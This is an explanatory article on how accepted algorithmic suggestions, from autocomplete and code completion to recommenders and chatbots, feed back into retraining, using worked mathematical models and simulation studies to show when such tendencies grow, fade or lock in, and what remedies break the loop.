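# How accepted algorithmic suggestions reinforce a model's tendencies and make them harder to question

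## How an accepted suggestion becomes evidence for the next one

An algorithmic suggestion is any output that a computer system offers for a person to take up, such as a recommended video, the second half of a sentence someone has started to type, or a chatbot's answer to a question about a lease. The program that produces it, called the model, has learned from examples, many of which come from the people who use it. A company that records which suggestions people accept can train the next version of the model on that record. This creates a feedback loop, in which the model's outputs shape people's choices and those choices shape later versions of the model.

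An observer can usually learn something about a person from what they choose. When a system has shown that person one option and withheld the rest, the choice also reflects the system, and the record seldom shows how much it reflects each. In *Human-AI Coevolution*, Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2023) reviewed research on the software that recommends products, posts and routes. They found only a handful of studies that examine the full loop, in which suggestions shape choices and those choices shape later suggestions. They also noted that researchers have no information on how often platforms retrain their models on data gathered after the models went into use.

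### One phrase, four steps

Gmail's Smart Compose is a good example because Google's engineers have described in some detail how it works. As a person types an email, the system suggests an ending for the sentence, which the person can accept by pressing Tab. *Gmail Smart Compose* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2019) includes an example from a message with the subject "Meet", in which the writer has typed "Look f" and the system suggests "orward to seeing you".

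Before that phrase appears, the model ranks options. It is a language model, a program that estimates which words are likely to come next, and Google trained it on about eight billion English messages. It extends several candidate endings word by word, drops the less likely ones along the way, and gives each finished candidate a confidence score based on its probability, adjusted for length. The writer sees only the top candidate, and only if its score clears a threshold. She would not see "Look forward to hearing from you" even if it scored almost as high.

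The adoption rate is the share of choices in which people take the system's suggestion instead of choosing for themselves. For a sense of its size in programming tools, programmers accept about 30% of the completions that the software company JetBrains displays to them, according to *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (2026), close to the 27.5% for GitHub's Copilot in 2022. Both figures are shares of the suggestions displayed, and the share of finished code that began as a suggestion may be higher or lower. The same paper notes, citing earlier research, that programmers often accept a snippet first and check it later. Pressing Tab to accept a suggestion can therefore mean that it is exactly what the programmer wanted, that it is close enough, or that she plans to fix it soon.

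The record doesn't show these differences. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system treats as a sign of preference, such as a click, a play or an accepted phrase, as opposed to a rating that someone gives on purpose. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, stress that such data are lopsided, because a click is a partial sign of liking, while the absence of a click could mean that the person disliked the item or never saw it. In the email case, the record is the sent message, which contains the same "Look forward to seeing you" whether she typed it or not, and doesn't include the runner-up.

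Retraining closes the circle. Besides the global model, Google trained a small personal model for each user on the past few months of that user's sent mail, and combined the two at every word:

P_final = α · P_personal + (1 − α) · P_global

Here α is a fixed weight between 0 and 1, and the blend predicted best in Google's tests when α was 0.4. Suppose the global model gives "seeing" a probability of 0.6 after "Look forward to", while the writer's own past mail gives it 0.3. The blend is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48. Over the next months, she accepts the suggestion often enough that the share in her sent mail rises to 0.5, which raises the blend to 0.56. The phrase now clears the threshold more easily, although her taste may not have changed.

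Training on sent mail creates a loop unless Google first removes the accepted words, though Chen and colleagues do not present their system as one. The cleaning steps they list for the global model's data include removing quoted messages, greetings and sign-offs, but not accepted suggestions. Even if she never wrote anything else, the blend could not exceed 0.76 while the global model stayed the same. Amplification is the growth of a tendency from one round to the next, and mathematical models make explicit the conditions that determine whether it happens and where it stops.

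### Two routes back into a model

Recommenders learn directly from behaviour by retraining on it. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes how current systems score each item for each user, sort the items by score and show the top of the list. Most platforms have few explicit ratings, so they fit the scores to logs of purchases, searches and time spent looking. In a classic version, each user and each item has a list of some 20 to 100 numbers, and the score comes from multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Training adjusts the numbers until high scores match past engagement. Each item has the same list for all users, so one person's click slightly changes the scores that other people get.

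Language models can learn from acceptance through a reward signal, a score used in training to make some outputs more likely and others less so. The code editor Cursor does this with its autocomplete. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the principle with a simplified reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one that the programmer rejects, and 0 for staying silent. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

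0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. Training on this reward therefore pushes the model to speak up when acceptance is likely enough and otherwise to show nothing. Whether the code is any good enters the sum only so far as programmers judge it before they press the key. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to put a new version in front of users and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. Cursor has since extended the approach to its coding agent, which carries out longer tasks; there, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report a new version as often as every five hours.

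Accepted suggestions can also enter a language model as new training text. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that, from 24 April 2026, it would train its models on data from individual users of its Copilot coding assistant unless they opt out. The data include outputs that users have accepted or modified. GitHub had already tried this with data from Microsoft employees, and it cites a higher acceptance rate as the improvement.

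Chatbot replies can also become training data. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default, including the models' replies. (For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chat window because the written policies did not address the question.) Five of the six also acknowledge training on public web pages. Someone who opts out may therefore still contribute to a later model by posting a chatbot-assisted essay online.

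Many products do not learn from their users in this way. King and colleagues found that developers typically leave business customers' data out of training, and GitHub exempts its Business and Enterprise plans. Google states in *Here's how we built Gmail to keep your data secure and private* (2026) that it does not train Gemini or its other foundation models, which are large and general-purpose, on personal emails. That statement does not cover small per-user models like those of 2019, and Google's help page *Use Smart Compose in Gmail* still describes suggestions tailored to the way a person normally writes. Cursor's engineers write that their own method is unusual because most other providers train on fixed datasets or on the judgements of paid labellers.

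Whether a model is in a feedback loop has to be established separately for each product. According to *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023), a model is in a feedback loop with its own training data only if the data used to retrain it depend on what the system decided. A hiring program that learns only from the outcomes of the people it selected meets this condition. A model retrained every week on data that would have looked the same without it does not.

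### Influence, loops and model collapse

A suggestion can change a person without any feedback loop to the model. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023) tested a writing assistant much like Smart Compose and found that its opinionated suggestions affected users' views. The experiment measured only the model's effect on people, so the finding would hold even if the model never changed afterwards.

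A full loop has more links, and each needs its own evidence. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, break the recommender case into what people engage with, what the system shows them and what they think. Each affects the next, and studies had found each effect in at least some settings. But the effects were often small or dependent on context, and the studies measured such different things that nobody could combine their results to demonstrate a full loop. For instance, evidence that a video site shows more extreme clips to an automated account that watches extreme clips does not show what human viewers come to believe.

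Model collapse is a different process, and it can happen without users. A generative model (one that produces text, images or video) trains on the output of an earlier model, a third trains on the output of the second, and quality declines along the chain. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes this mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data. For example, if a rare phrase happens to be missing from one model's output, it is also missing from the next model's training data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when training uses only synthetic data and says even a small proportion can cause it, but also reports that developers can ease the problem by accumulating real data from one generation to the next. These claims seem to conflict partly because researchers use the term differently. *Position*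 (2025) lists several definitions, from any rise in error compared with training on real data alone to the disappearance of parts of the real distribution. A little synthetic data may be enough to cause the mild kind of collapse but far too little to cause the severe kind.

Writers still conflate the two loops. *Social Physics* (2026) moves within a few sentences from recommenders that learn from behaviour they have changed to generative models that collapse. But collapse makes a model worse, whereas the model in the email loop may get steadily better at predicting the writer, because the writer is becoming easier for it to predict.

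Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, base their main argument on this difference. Language models learn from human behaviour, which is increasingly shaped by contact with language models, so later models will learn from people whom earlier models have already influenced. They place this loop "one step upstream" of model collapse because the influence reaches the person before anybody records the behaviour as human data.

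If they are right, the standard remedies for collapse don't address the problem. Two years on, the email writer has switched Smart Compose off but still types "Look forward to seeing you" out of habit. A filter that removes machine-written text will correctly keep her message. Paying people to write new text doesn't help either if they have picked up the same habits. The corpus then contains no machine-written text, but it still reflects behaviour that people learned from the model. A thousand people who learned a phrase from one autocomplete provide far less evidence that people like it than a thousand who arrived at it separately, and no one can tell from the text which happened.

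The argument is weaker against another remedy that Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno mention, which is to keep data from before these models existed. That data is independent of the models, but an archive from 2015 cannot show how people would write or decide today if they had never used a chatbot. One could also object that human habits have never been independent of the surrounding media, and Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno themselves draw a comparison with the printing press. They see the speed, scale and privacy of the exchange as new. They cite studies that found vocabulary typical of language models in academic writing and even in podcasts, but they say that the evidence cannot yet show how widely people hand over actual decisions, and that the full loop, from influenced people back into training, remains unstudied.

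### A tendency need not be an error

The suggestions that spread this way are sometimes mistakes, but not always. In another of Google's samples, the earlier email reads "Tuesday is great!" and the system completes the "T" in "I will work on T" as "Tuesday". Had it offered "Thursday", anyone could have checked the earlier email and seen that the suggestion was wrong, because there is a ground truth, a correct answer that one can establish independently of the model and its effects.

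No outside fact makes "Look forward to seeing you" a right or wrong suggestion. A model that regularly favours it over "See you then" has a tendency, which may or may not be an error. Google's engineers scored suggestions against what they called a ground truth, the words the user actually wrote. That works well for mail written without the system's help. In mail written with it, some of those words are accepted suggestions, so the score partly measures how well the model's output matches its own earlier output.

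Calling a tendency a bias requires a standard, and different standards can lead to different conclusions. When the engineers typed that they were meeting an investor next week, the model suggested "Did you want to meet him"; for a nurse it suggested "her". The model was biased by the standard that a pronoun should not depend on occupation when the text gives no other clue, but it may have been accurate by the standard of matching how often past emails pair each job with each pronoun. Google responded by removing every suggestion that contained a gendered pronoun. That required somebody to notice the pattern, object to it, and have the power to change the product. Many of the tendencies that matter most, in advice or in political framing, have no agreed standard.

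People who take a doctor's or a lawyer's advice can usually ask for reasons, get a second opinion or complain to someone responsible. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno fear that advice from a language model may become "largely uncontestable", because its reasoning is opaque and nobody is accountable for it. Contestability is people's practical ability to notice, challenge and change what a system does to them. The four-step loop bears directly on this ability, since a log of acceptances records that someone pressed Tab but not any reservations they had. Does adoption strengthen a model's tendencies, so that a slight lean becomes the ordinary way of writing or choosing? And does it also weaken the independent habits, visible alternatives and channels of complaint that people need to question those tendencies?

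## Mathematical models of when a tendency grows or fades

Suppose a system offers people two equally good options, A and B. The adoption rate is 60%, and the people who choose for themselves split evenly. After each round, the developer retrains the model on only that round's choices. By luck, A got 55% of the choices in the first round.

Suppose 60% of people follow a system's suggestion and the other 40% choose independently, splitting evenly between options A and B. If A received 55% of the choices in the last round and the system suggests each option in proportion to its share, 55% of people see A suggested next. The followers add 0.6 × 55 = 33 percentage points to A's share and the independent choosers add 20, for a total of 53%. The round after that gives 51.8%. A's lead over an even split shrinks to 60% of its previous size each round, so it fades even though most people follow the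 suggestion.

If the system always suggests the leading option, every follower picks A, whose share jumps to 60 + 20 = 80% and stays there. Only the rule that turns past choices into the next suggestion has changed. Many products are closer to this second rule. Smart Compose shows only its top candidate, and recommenders show the top of a sorted list.

An intermediate rule suggests A with probability s² / (s² + (1 − s)²), where s is A's share. A share of 55% then gives A 59.9% of the suggestions and 55.9% of the next round's choices, and the share keeps rising until it settles at 72.4%. Near an even split, the suggestion rate rises two points for every point A's share rises. A small lead grows if this ratio times the adoption rate is above 1 (here 2 × 0.6 = 1.2) and fades if it is below 1 (in the proportional case, 1 × 0.6 = 0.6). Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between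 opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, point to the same contrast between two earlier models of product recommendation. Only the recommender that favoured popular products more than proportionally could distort the market and create hits.

The rule matters even more if the options are not equally popular. Suppose 60% of the independent choosers prefer B, but A starts with 55%. Under the proportional rule, A's share falls towards 40%, the share who would choose it unaided. Under the leader rule, A gets 60 + 16 = 76% and keeps its lead. At any adoption rate above 50%, the leader stays ahead even if no independent chooser picks it.

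### Early chance and the Pólya urn

The example assumes that there are enough people for chance to average out after the first round, and that the model discards data from older rounds. Real logs often start small and accumulate. The Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how chance can affect the outcome in that case. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats.

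The first draw moves red's share from a half to either two thirds or one third, but the hundredth moves it by less than one percentage point. The share therefore settles down, at a level that depends mostly on the first few draws. Every long-run share between 0 and 100% is equally likely. A person who came across the urn when it was steadily 80% red might wrongly conclude that something favours red.

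The urn corresponds to a system that suggests options in proportion to all past choices, with an adoption rate of 100%. If the adoption rate is 60%, the remaining choices are made independently, and the options are equally good, an early lead shrinks towards zero on average. It shrinks slowly because each new choice is a smaller part of the record, which has to grow almost sixfold to halve the lead. If A has 55% of the first 1,000 choices, its expected share is still 50.8% after 100,000. Retraining on only the latest round would bring A's expected share below that in four rounds. Keeping old data protects a model from sudden swings, but it also makes early chance leads last longer.

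Personalised recommenders can behave like the urn. In *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, Burghardt and Lerman (2022) simulated 4,000 users with fixed tastes choosing among 200 items. When the system recommended the item it predicted each user would like most, the same item could be very popular in one run and unpopular in another.

### Stable models and best models

A feedback loop may stabilize at a bad outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) provide the standard mathematics for this in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it changes the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

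Let θ stand for a model's settings, D(θ) for the data that arise when that model is in use, and ℓ for its loss, a measure of prediction error. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

The best model has the lowest performative risk, whereas a stable model does at least as well as any other model on the data that it produces itself. Retraining a stable model on that data returns the same model.

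Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each case has a feature X, equal to +1 or −1. The model forecasts a probability of ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the bias that exists without the model and ε is the strength of the model's influence. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the best one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose that X = +1 marks viewers who like a certain kind of film, that 70% of them would watch a new one unprompted (μ = 0.2), and that ε is also 0.2. A model trained on old data forecasts 70%, and its influence raises the rate to 74%. The retrained model forecasts 74%, which raises the rate to 74.8%. With further retraining, the rate approaches 75%, so the lean above 50% grows from 20 points towards a limit of 25.

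The best model forecasts that 83.3% of these viewers will watch, almost seven points more than the 76.7% who then do, whereas the stable model's forecast is exactly right on average. But the best model has a lower squared error (0.183 against 0.188), because its exaggerated forecast leads more viewers to watch, which makes each of them easier to predict. "Best" in this theory means best at predicting, so a developer can improve a model's score by making people more predictable.

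Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, where ε is the most the data can shift per unit change in the model, β measures how quickly the loss's slope changes, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. The distance therefore shrinks each time if εβ/γ is below 1. In the paper's simplest example of retraining that never settles, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least ½ and 1 otherwise, so the forecast alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen with a traffic app that sends every driver to the road it expects to be clear.

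If the loss is well behaved and the model's influence is weak, the stable and best models are also close together. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points converge on a model with the highest possible performative risk. When retraining no longer changes a model, a developer can conclude only that the model fits the data it helped to create.

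### When tastes change too

In the examples so far, people would return to their old choices if the suggestions stopped. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let each exposure change a user's interest in an item for good. They call a loop degenerate if interest can move arbitrarily far from where it started. In their simplest version,

next interest = (1 + k) × current interest + b.

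If k is positive, interest compounds. With k = 0.1 and b = 0, it doubles in about seven exposures. If k is slightly negative, perhaps because people get bored, interest settles at −b/k instead. Whether the tendency grows or fades therefore depends on the sign of k, which has to be determined through experiments with people.

Jiang and colleagues also prove a more general result: when interest moves partly at random and an item keeps appearing, interest degenerates under what they describe as "very mild conditions". However, their weak kind of degeneracy includes even a user whose interest nearly always returns to normal but once in a long while swings further than ever before. Interest stays extreme only under the strong kind, which they prove for cases where interest beyond some level keeps moving outwards on average.

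They then simulated a recommender that showed a user five items at a time from a pool of 100. Under every system except one that chose at random, the user's strongest interests and the items shown soon narrowed to the same five. A system that knew the user's interests perfectly changed them faster than systems that had to learn from clicks. The simulated user's tastes were already prone to becoming more extreme, so even random recommendations had this effect, though much more slowly.

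In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) object that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated, whereas real recommenders use a click on one item to predict interest in similar ones. They study the classic kind of recommender, which scores items by multiplying lists of numbers. Their central assumption is that a user always likes a favoured item a bit more than the system predicts, and a disfavoured item a bit less. When this effect is set to a moderate strength, users click an item 79% of the time when the system predicts 62%. The system then raises its prediction, but the user's interest rises too, so the prediction never catches up. The system is stationary only if the user is indifferent to everything, and any slight preference moves it away from that state.

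The drift almost disappears at the extremes. When the system predicts 88%, the excess is only half a percentage point. Growth therefore becomes very slow, and the paper leaves its rate an open question. The proof also depends heavily on defining the user's taste relative to the system's latest prediction. If tastes were fixed, the predictions would catch up with them and the amplification would end.

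Kalimeris and colleagues tested a remedy on Facebook's video recommender for three weeks, with 37,000 users in each of two groups. All had been seeing a lot of borderline nudity, which the platform's rules allow. For one group, the system multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. That group saw progressively fewer of them, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%. The result suggests that the heavy exposure didn't reflect what these users wanted most, but the test didn't measure whether the recommender had changed their tastes.

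Rossi and colleagues reach a milder conclusion because they assume that a user's original opinion keeps influencing her, which limits how extreme she can become. In their model, opinions lie between −1 and +1, and each new opinion is a weighted average of the user's original opinion, her current one and the position of the latest article, which is either −1 or +1. If her original opinion and the article have equal weight, a user who starts at 0.2 and sees only +1 articles ends up at 0.6, halfway between her starting point and the extreme.

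### Where the loop closes

A suggestion can affect several parts of a system at once. Pagan and colleagues distinguish five kinds of feedback loop by the part that the suggestion changes. They simulated each kind with 1,000 users in two groups and a system that decided whether to recommend a single item.

| Loop | What the suggestion changes | Result in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who uses the system | Users without a recommendation left, and newcomers tended to come from the larger group; group 2 fell from 504 users to 89 |
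| Individual | What people are interested in | Interests polarised, with group 1 very keen and group 2 hardly interested |
| Feature | The recorded behaviour from which the system estimates interest | The record at first understated group 2's interest by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1; this error disappeared |
| Model | Which examples enter the training data | Predictions soon became accurate for group 1 but took much longer for group 2 |
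| Outcome | Whether people click, with their interest unchanged | Predictions drifted about 0.2 above true interest for group 1 and 0.2 below it for group 2 |

The feature loop reduced a bias, measured against users' true interest, which the simulation specified in advance. New clicks accurately reflected that interest and gradually outweighed the faulty record. This process can't correct the individual loop, because there the interest itself changes and the clicks accurately reflect the new one. In the model loop, the system learned only from people to whom it had recommended the item, much as a predictive policing system records crime only where it sends patrols. Group 2 eventually benefited because a few members with misleadingly high scores received the recommendation by mistake, and their responses supplied the missing data.

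A product's click rate may rise because an item is at the top of the page, because viewers have come to like the item, or because the viewers who disliked it have left. Two products with the same rising click rate can therefore need different remedies.

### Counting the same evidence twice

People may also become more confident in their beliefs because a chatbot repeats those beliefs back to them. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) derive a condition under which this leads to lock-in, a state in which a dominant belief persists despite contrary evidence.

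In their model, everyone tries to estimate the same unknown number. Each user makes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement every round. The language model combines all users' beliefs, giving each a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the language model's combined belief a weight of λ₂. A weight of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. Users do not talk to each other.

Confidence can be counted in measurements, so that someone with a confidence of 10 is as sure as ten independent measurements would justify. With M users, one round trip from users to the model and back gives

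new confidence = own evidence + M × λ₁ × λ₂ × old confidence.

If the number of users (M) multiplied by the two weights (λ₁ and λ₂) is above 1, each pass through the feedback loop returns more confidence than went in. With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the product is 100 × 0.11 × 0.11 = 1.21. With both weights at 0.09, it is 0.81, so each pass returns less confidence than went in.

Suppose each user makes ten measurements and then stops, and the model has no evidence of its own. With weights of 0.11, a user's confidence rises from 10 to 10 + 12.1 = 22.1 after one round trip. Nearly all the increase is legitimate, because it comes from 99 other people's measurements. But the model then takes in these raised confidences as new evidence, and confidence rises to 36.7 after the second round trip. After 16 round trips, each user is more confident than the group's 1,000 measurements could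 justify. With weights of 0.09, confidence levels off at about 53.

When the product is above 1, new measurements do not solve the problem. They accumulate at a steady rate while the recycled confidence multiplies, so each new measurement counts for less than the one before. The group's estimate settles on a value that reflects the errors in its early measurements. Qiu and colleagues ran 15 simulations at each of three settings. With a product of 0.9, beliefs converged on the truth. At 1.0, they still tended towards it, but with too much confidence. At 1.1, every run converged on a false value.

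The theorem shows only that the frozen estimate has zero chance of being exactly right, so a "false" estimate may be just slightly off. With 100 users whose errors are independent, it could be quite accurate. It would be much worse if all users started with the same misconception, or if the truth later changed.

If the model averages its users' beliefs, each has a weight of 1/M, and the product reduces to λ₂ however many users there are. The product then exceeds 1 only if people trust the model more than themselves. In this theory, a large population is dangerous only if the model treats each additional user as independent evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge part of this in a footnote, noting that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

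The theorem also assumes that users ignore where the model's views came from. If each user instead knew exactly what she had contributed and subtracted it from the model's answer, the product for weights of 0.11 would fall only from 1.21 to 99 × 0.0121 = 1.198, because the other 99 users' beliefs would still contain the model's earlier answers. A general discount works better, since the loop dies out if users lower their trust in the model from 0.11 to below 0.091. The most effective change would be for the developer to train the model only on what users believed before they consulted it, which would count their evidence once and remove the loop.

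Whether people ignore the source is an empirical question. Qiu and colleagues cite research suggesting that users see language models as objective third parties. But *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle* (Nasraoui and Shafto, 2016) cites cognitive science research showing that people do consider why another person selected the evidence in front of them. This is harder with a chatbot, because its answers seldom show whose opinions they reflect.

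Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small language model, to simulate 100 people and see how lock-in might look in ordinary language. The simulated people held opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which was given all their opinions and had no other information about the topic. On all four topics, opinions that had ranged widely ended up close together near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

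The instructions probably contributed to this. They told the simulated people that the authority had expertise, limited each opinion to fewer than ten words, and required an unambiguous stance. The instruction for combining the group's opinions was to choose one existing opinion, which resembles suggesting the leader more than suggesting in proportion. The people also received no new evidence, and the topics had no agreed answer, so the simulation shows convergence but cannot show that a group gets stuck on a falsehood. (The paper separately looks for falling diversity in real chat logs.)

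*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* by Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) presents a rival model, in which the harm comes from giving some people's information too much weight. People receive one piece of information each at the start and then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts and an AI system. They always reach a consensus, with or without the AI, but how much each person's information counts towards it varies. If people talk mostly within their own group, the majority's information already has too much weight, and an AI system that quickly retrains on current beliefs feeds that distortion back to everyone. When the system updates faster than a certain speed, practically no way of weighting its training data reliably improves on having no AI across a broad range of social networks. Some weightings do when it updates more slowly. Separate systems trained on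 local or topic-specific data improve learning even when they update fast.

### What breaks the loop

Slower updating helps in several of these models. Kalimeris and colleagues found that smaller adjustments after each click kept recommendations more varied, and *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, describes a method that penalises large changes between successive versions of a model. But updating slowly adds no information about what people would choose unaided, and in the urn model it preserves the imbalance that arose early by chance.

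Exploration adds information by showing people some options that the model does not rank highest. Nasraoui and Shafto point out that without it, user responses can reveal that an item the system favoured is unpopular, but not that an item it rejected would have been popular, because nobody sees the rejected item. They call these unseen items a blind spot and model a remedy in which a fixed share of what people see comes from an unfiltered sample.

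In Burghardt and Lerman's simulation, occasional random recommendations made the system more accurate, item popularity less dependent on luck, and items more popular on average. In Rossi and colleagues' model, random recommendations make opinions less extreme but reduce clicks. If the system picks a fifth of the articles at random, the user whose opinion would have ended up at 0.6 averages 0.5 instead, and her click rate falls from 80% to 70%. The results differ because Burghardt and Lerman's users have fixed tastes, so the main problem is the system's lack of information about those tastes, which random recommendations correct. Rossi and colleagues' user clicks more as her opinion becomes more extreme, so anything that moderates her opinion also reduces clicks.

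Exploration can even make things worse. When Jiang and colleagues added a little noise to the system that knew the user's interests perfectly, those interests degenerated faster, because the noise helped the system find the items the user was most susceptible to. Larger amounts of noise slowed the degeneration. A steadily growing pool of items was a more dependable remedy, because it lets a system limit how often it shows any one item.

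The developer in the opening example could also train the model only on a group of people who see no suggestions. The model would then learn an even split no matter which option leads among everyone else. This meets Pagan and colleagues' condition for having no model loop, because the training data no longer depend on the system's suggestions. The group must be large enough, because with 50 people, chance alone typically moves A's share by seven percentage points. Its members must also not have formed their habits from earlier suggestions, which is hard to ensure once a product is widely used.

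Developers can also correct the logs they already have. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) gives a toy example in which a film recommender wrongly infers that two users have the same taste, because its earlier recommendations determined which ratings it saw. The paper argues that a system can avoid the loop by estimating the ratings that would result from a recommendation, instead of using the logged ratings as they are.

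One common correction of this kind gives more weight to records that the system was unlikely to produce. Suppose the system in the opening example suggests A to 900 people and B to 100, chosen at random. With 60% adoption, 720 of the first group and 20 of the second choose A, so A accounts for 74% of choices in the raw log. The developer then divides each count by the probability of the suggestion those people saw. A gets 720/0.9 + 20/0.1 = 1,000 and B gets 180/0.9 + 80/0.1 = 1,000, so the corrected log is evenly split.

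The method fails if the system always suggests the leader, since no records then exist of people who saw B suggested. It also needs an accurate record of the probabilities, and rare suggestions make the result noisy because a few people count for so much. Most importantly, it corrects the model's estimate of people's current tastes but does not undo any change in them. In Jiang and colleagues' simulation, the user's interests narrowed faster when the model's estimate of them was perfect.

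## Simulations of repeated recommendation and retraining

Most models in the previous section have only a few options and similar users. A real shop has thousands of products and customers with long, uneven purchase histories, and nobody has a formula for what happens when a modern recommender retrains on those histories every month. Researchers can instead simulate the process in rounds. In each round, the recommender makes suggestions to artificial users, the users choose by rules the researchers wrote, and the recommender retrains on those choices. The researchers can then rerun the same population with a different recommender, or with none, which no company can do with its customers.

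In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2018), Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. In each round, users picked one item based on how much they expected to like it and how high it was ranked. The benchmark was an ideal recommender that knew everyone's true tastes, because people with similar tastes would make some of the same choices even under perfect recommendations. When a system trained only once, users' choices became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference later faded. When it retrained in each of 90 rounds, homogenisation kept growing, and users got no more out of their choices. The users who got the least tended to be the most homogenised.

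Part of this result depends on which users are compared. Chaney and colleagues compared each user with the one the recommender rated most similar. Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation as Experiment*, rebuilt the simulation and at first paired users by their true tastes. The two versions differ by one line of code among hundreds, yet when users were paired by true tastes, two standard recommenders made them less alike than the ideal one did. The original method pairs users whom the system treats alike, so it is likely to find overlap. However, Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, and every recommender except the random one still produced more overlap than the ideal.

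Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, simulated 20 rounds of recommendations, starting from real ratings that 6,040 people gave to 3,706 films. The average popularity of the films that three recommenders suggested rose, and the recorded genre profiles of men and women converged. Women were 28% of the users and had given a quarter of the ratings. Their profiles changed more than men's, moving towards an overall average based mostly on men's ratings. The paper stresses that these are changes in the system's record of people's tastes. The simulated users chose films only by their position in the list, so a real woman's profile might drift less if she skipped films she disliked.

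Newer recommenders' suggestions also become more concentrated with repeated retraining. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) found this for nearly every recommender they tested, using four datasets and about 50 simulated rounds of retraining. They also rearranged each list to give less popular items more room. On a large set of film ratings, the benefit lasted throughout the simulation if the adjustment was strong, but it was sometimes quite small on sparser data from the review site Epinions.

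### More varied people, less varied crowds

Researchers have disagreed about whether recommenders widen or narrow what an individual consumes. Some report a "diversity paradox", in which each person's choices become more varied but different people's choices become more alike. For example, a shop might suggest the same bestselling coffee to everyone who has never bought coffee there. Customers who accept the suggestion add something new to their baskets, but because they all add the same coffee, their baskets become more similar.

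*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) examined the paradox using real records of what American volunteers bought on Amazon from 2018 to 2020 and what users of the music site Last.fm played from 2006 to 2008. After removing people with long gaps in their records, the team had 1,021 shoppers with 1,448 items and 366 listeners with 9,254 artists.

They trained each recommender on the first six months of data and then simulated 24 months day by day. Each artificial user made as many choices each day as the real person did. With a probability equal to the adoption rate, she took an item from the recommender's list of 20, with higher-scored items more likely to be chosen. Otherwise she chose for herself from a set in which 40% of the items were popular with everyone, 40% were ones she had often consumed before and 20% were new to her. At the end of each month,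 they retrained the recommender on the accumulated choices (in the second year, on the latest twelve months plus the original data).

The team ran the simulation five times at each of five adoption rates (0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%), with eight recommenders. The simplest, ItemKNN, suggests items that often occur together with those a user already has. Another, SpectralCF, treats all the purchases as one large network and looks for broad patterns in it. Two of the eight also use information such as a person's age or a product's category.

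They measure variety with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if a listener spreads her plays evenly over the artists she has played, and it approaches 1 if nearly all her plays go to one of many artists. Five artists with two plays each give 0, whereas one artist with six plays and four with one play each give 0.4.

After 24 months, listeners with higher adoption rates spread their listening clearly more evenly under all eight recommenders. Among shoppers, the increase in evenness was mild, and with some recommenders it appeared only at high adoption rates. But total sales on Amazon became more concentrated as adoption rose. With SpectralCF, their Gini coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed suggestions and 0.95 when everybody did. In one selected example, coffee sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 80% than at 20%, while all the other items lost sales,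 with electrical outlets down 86%.

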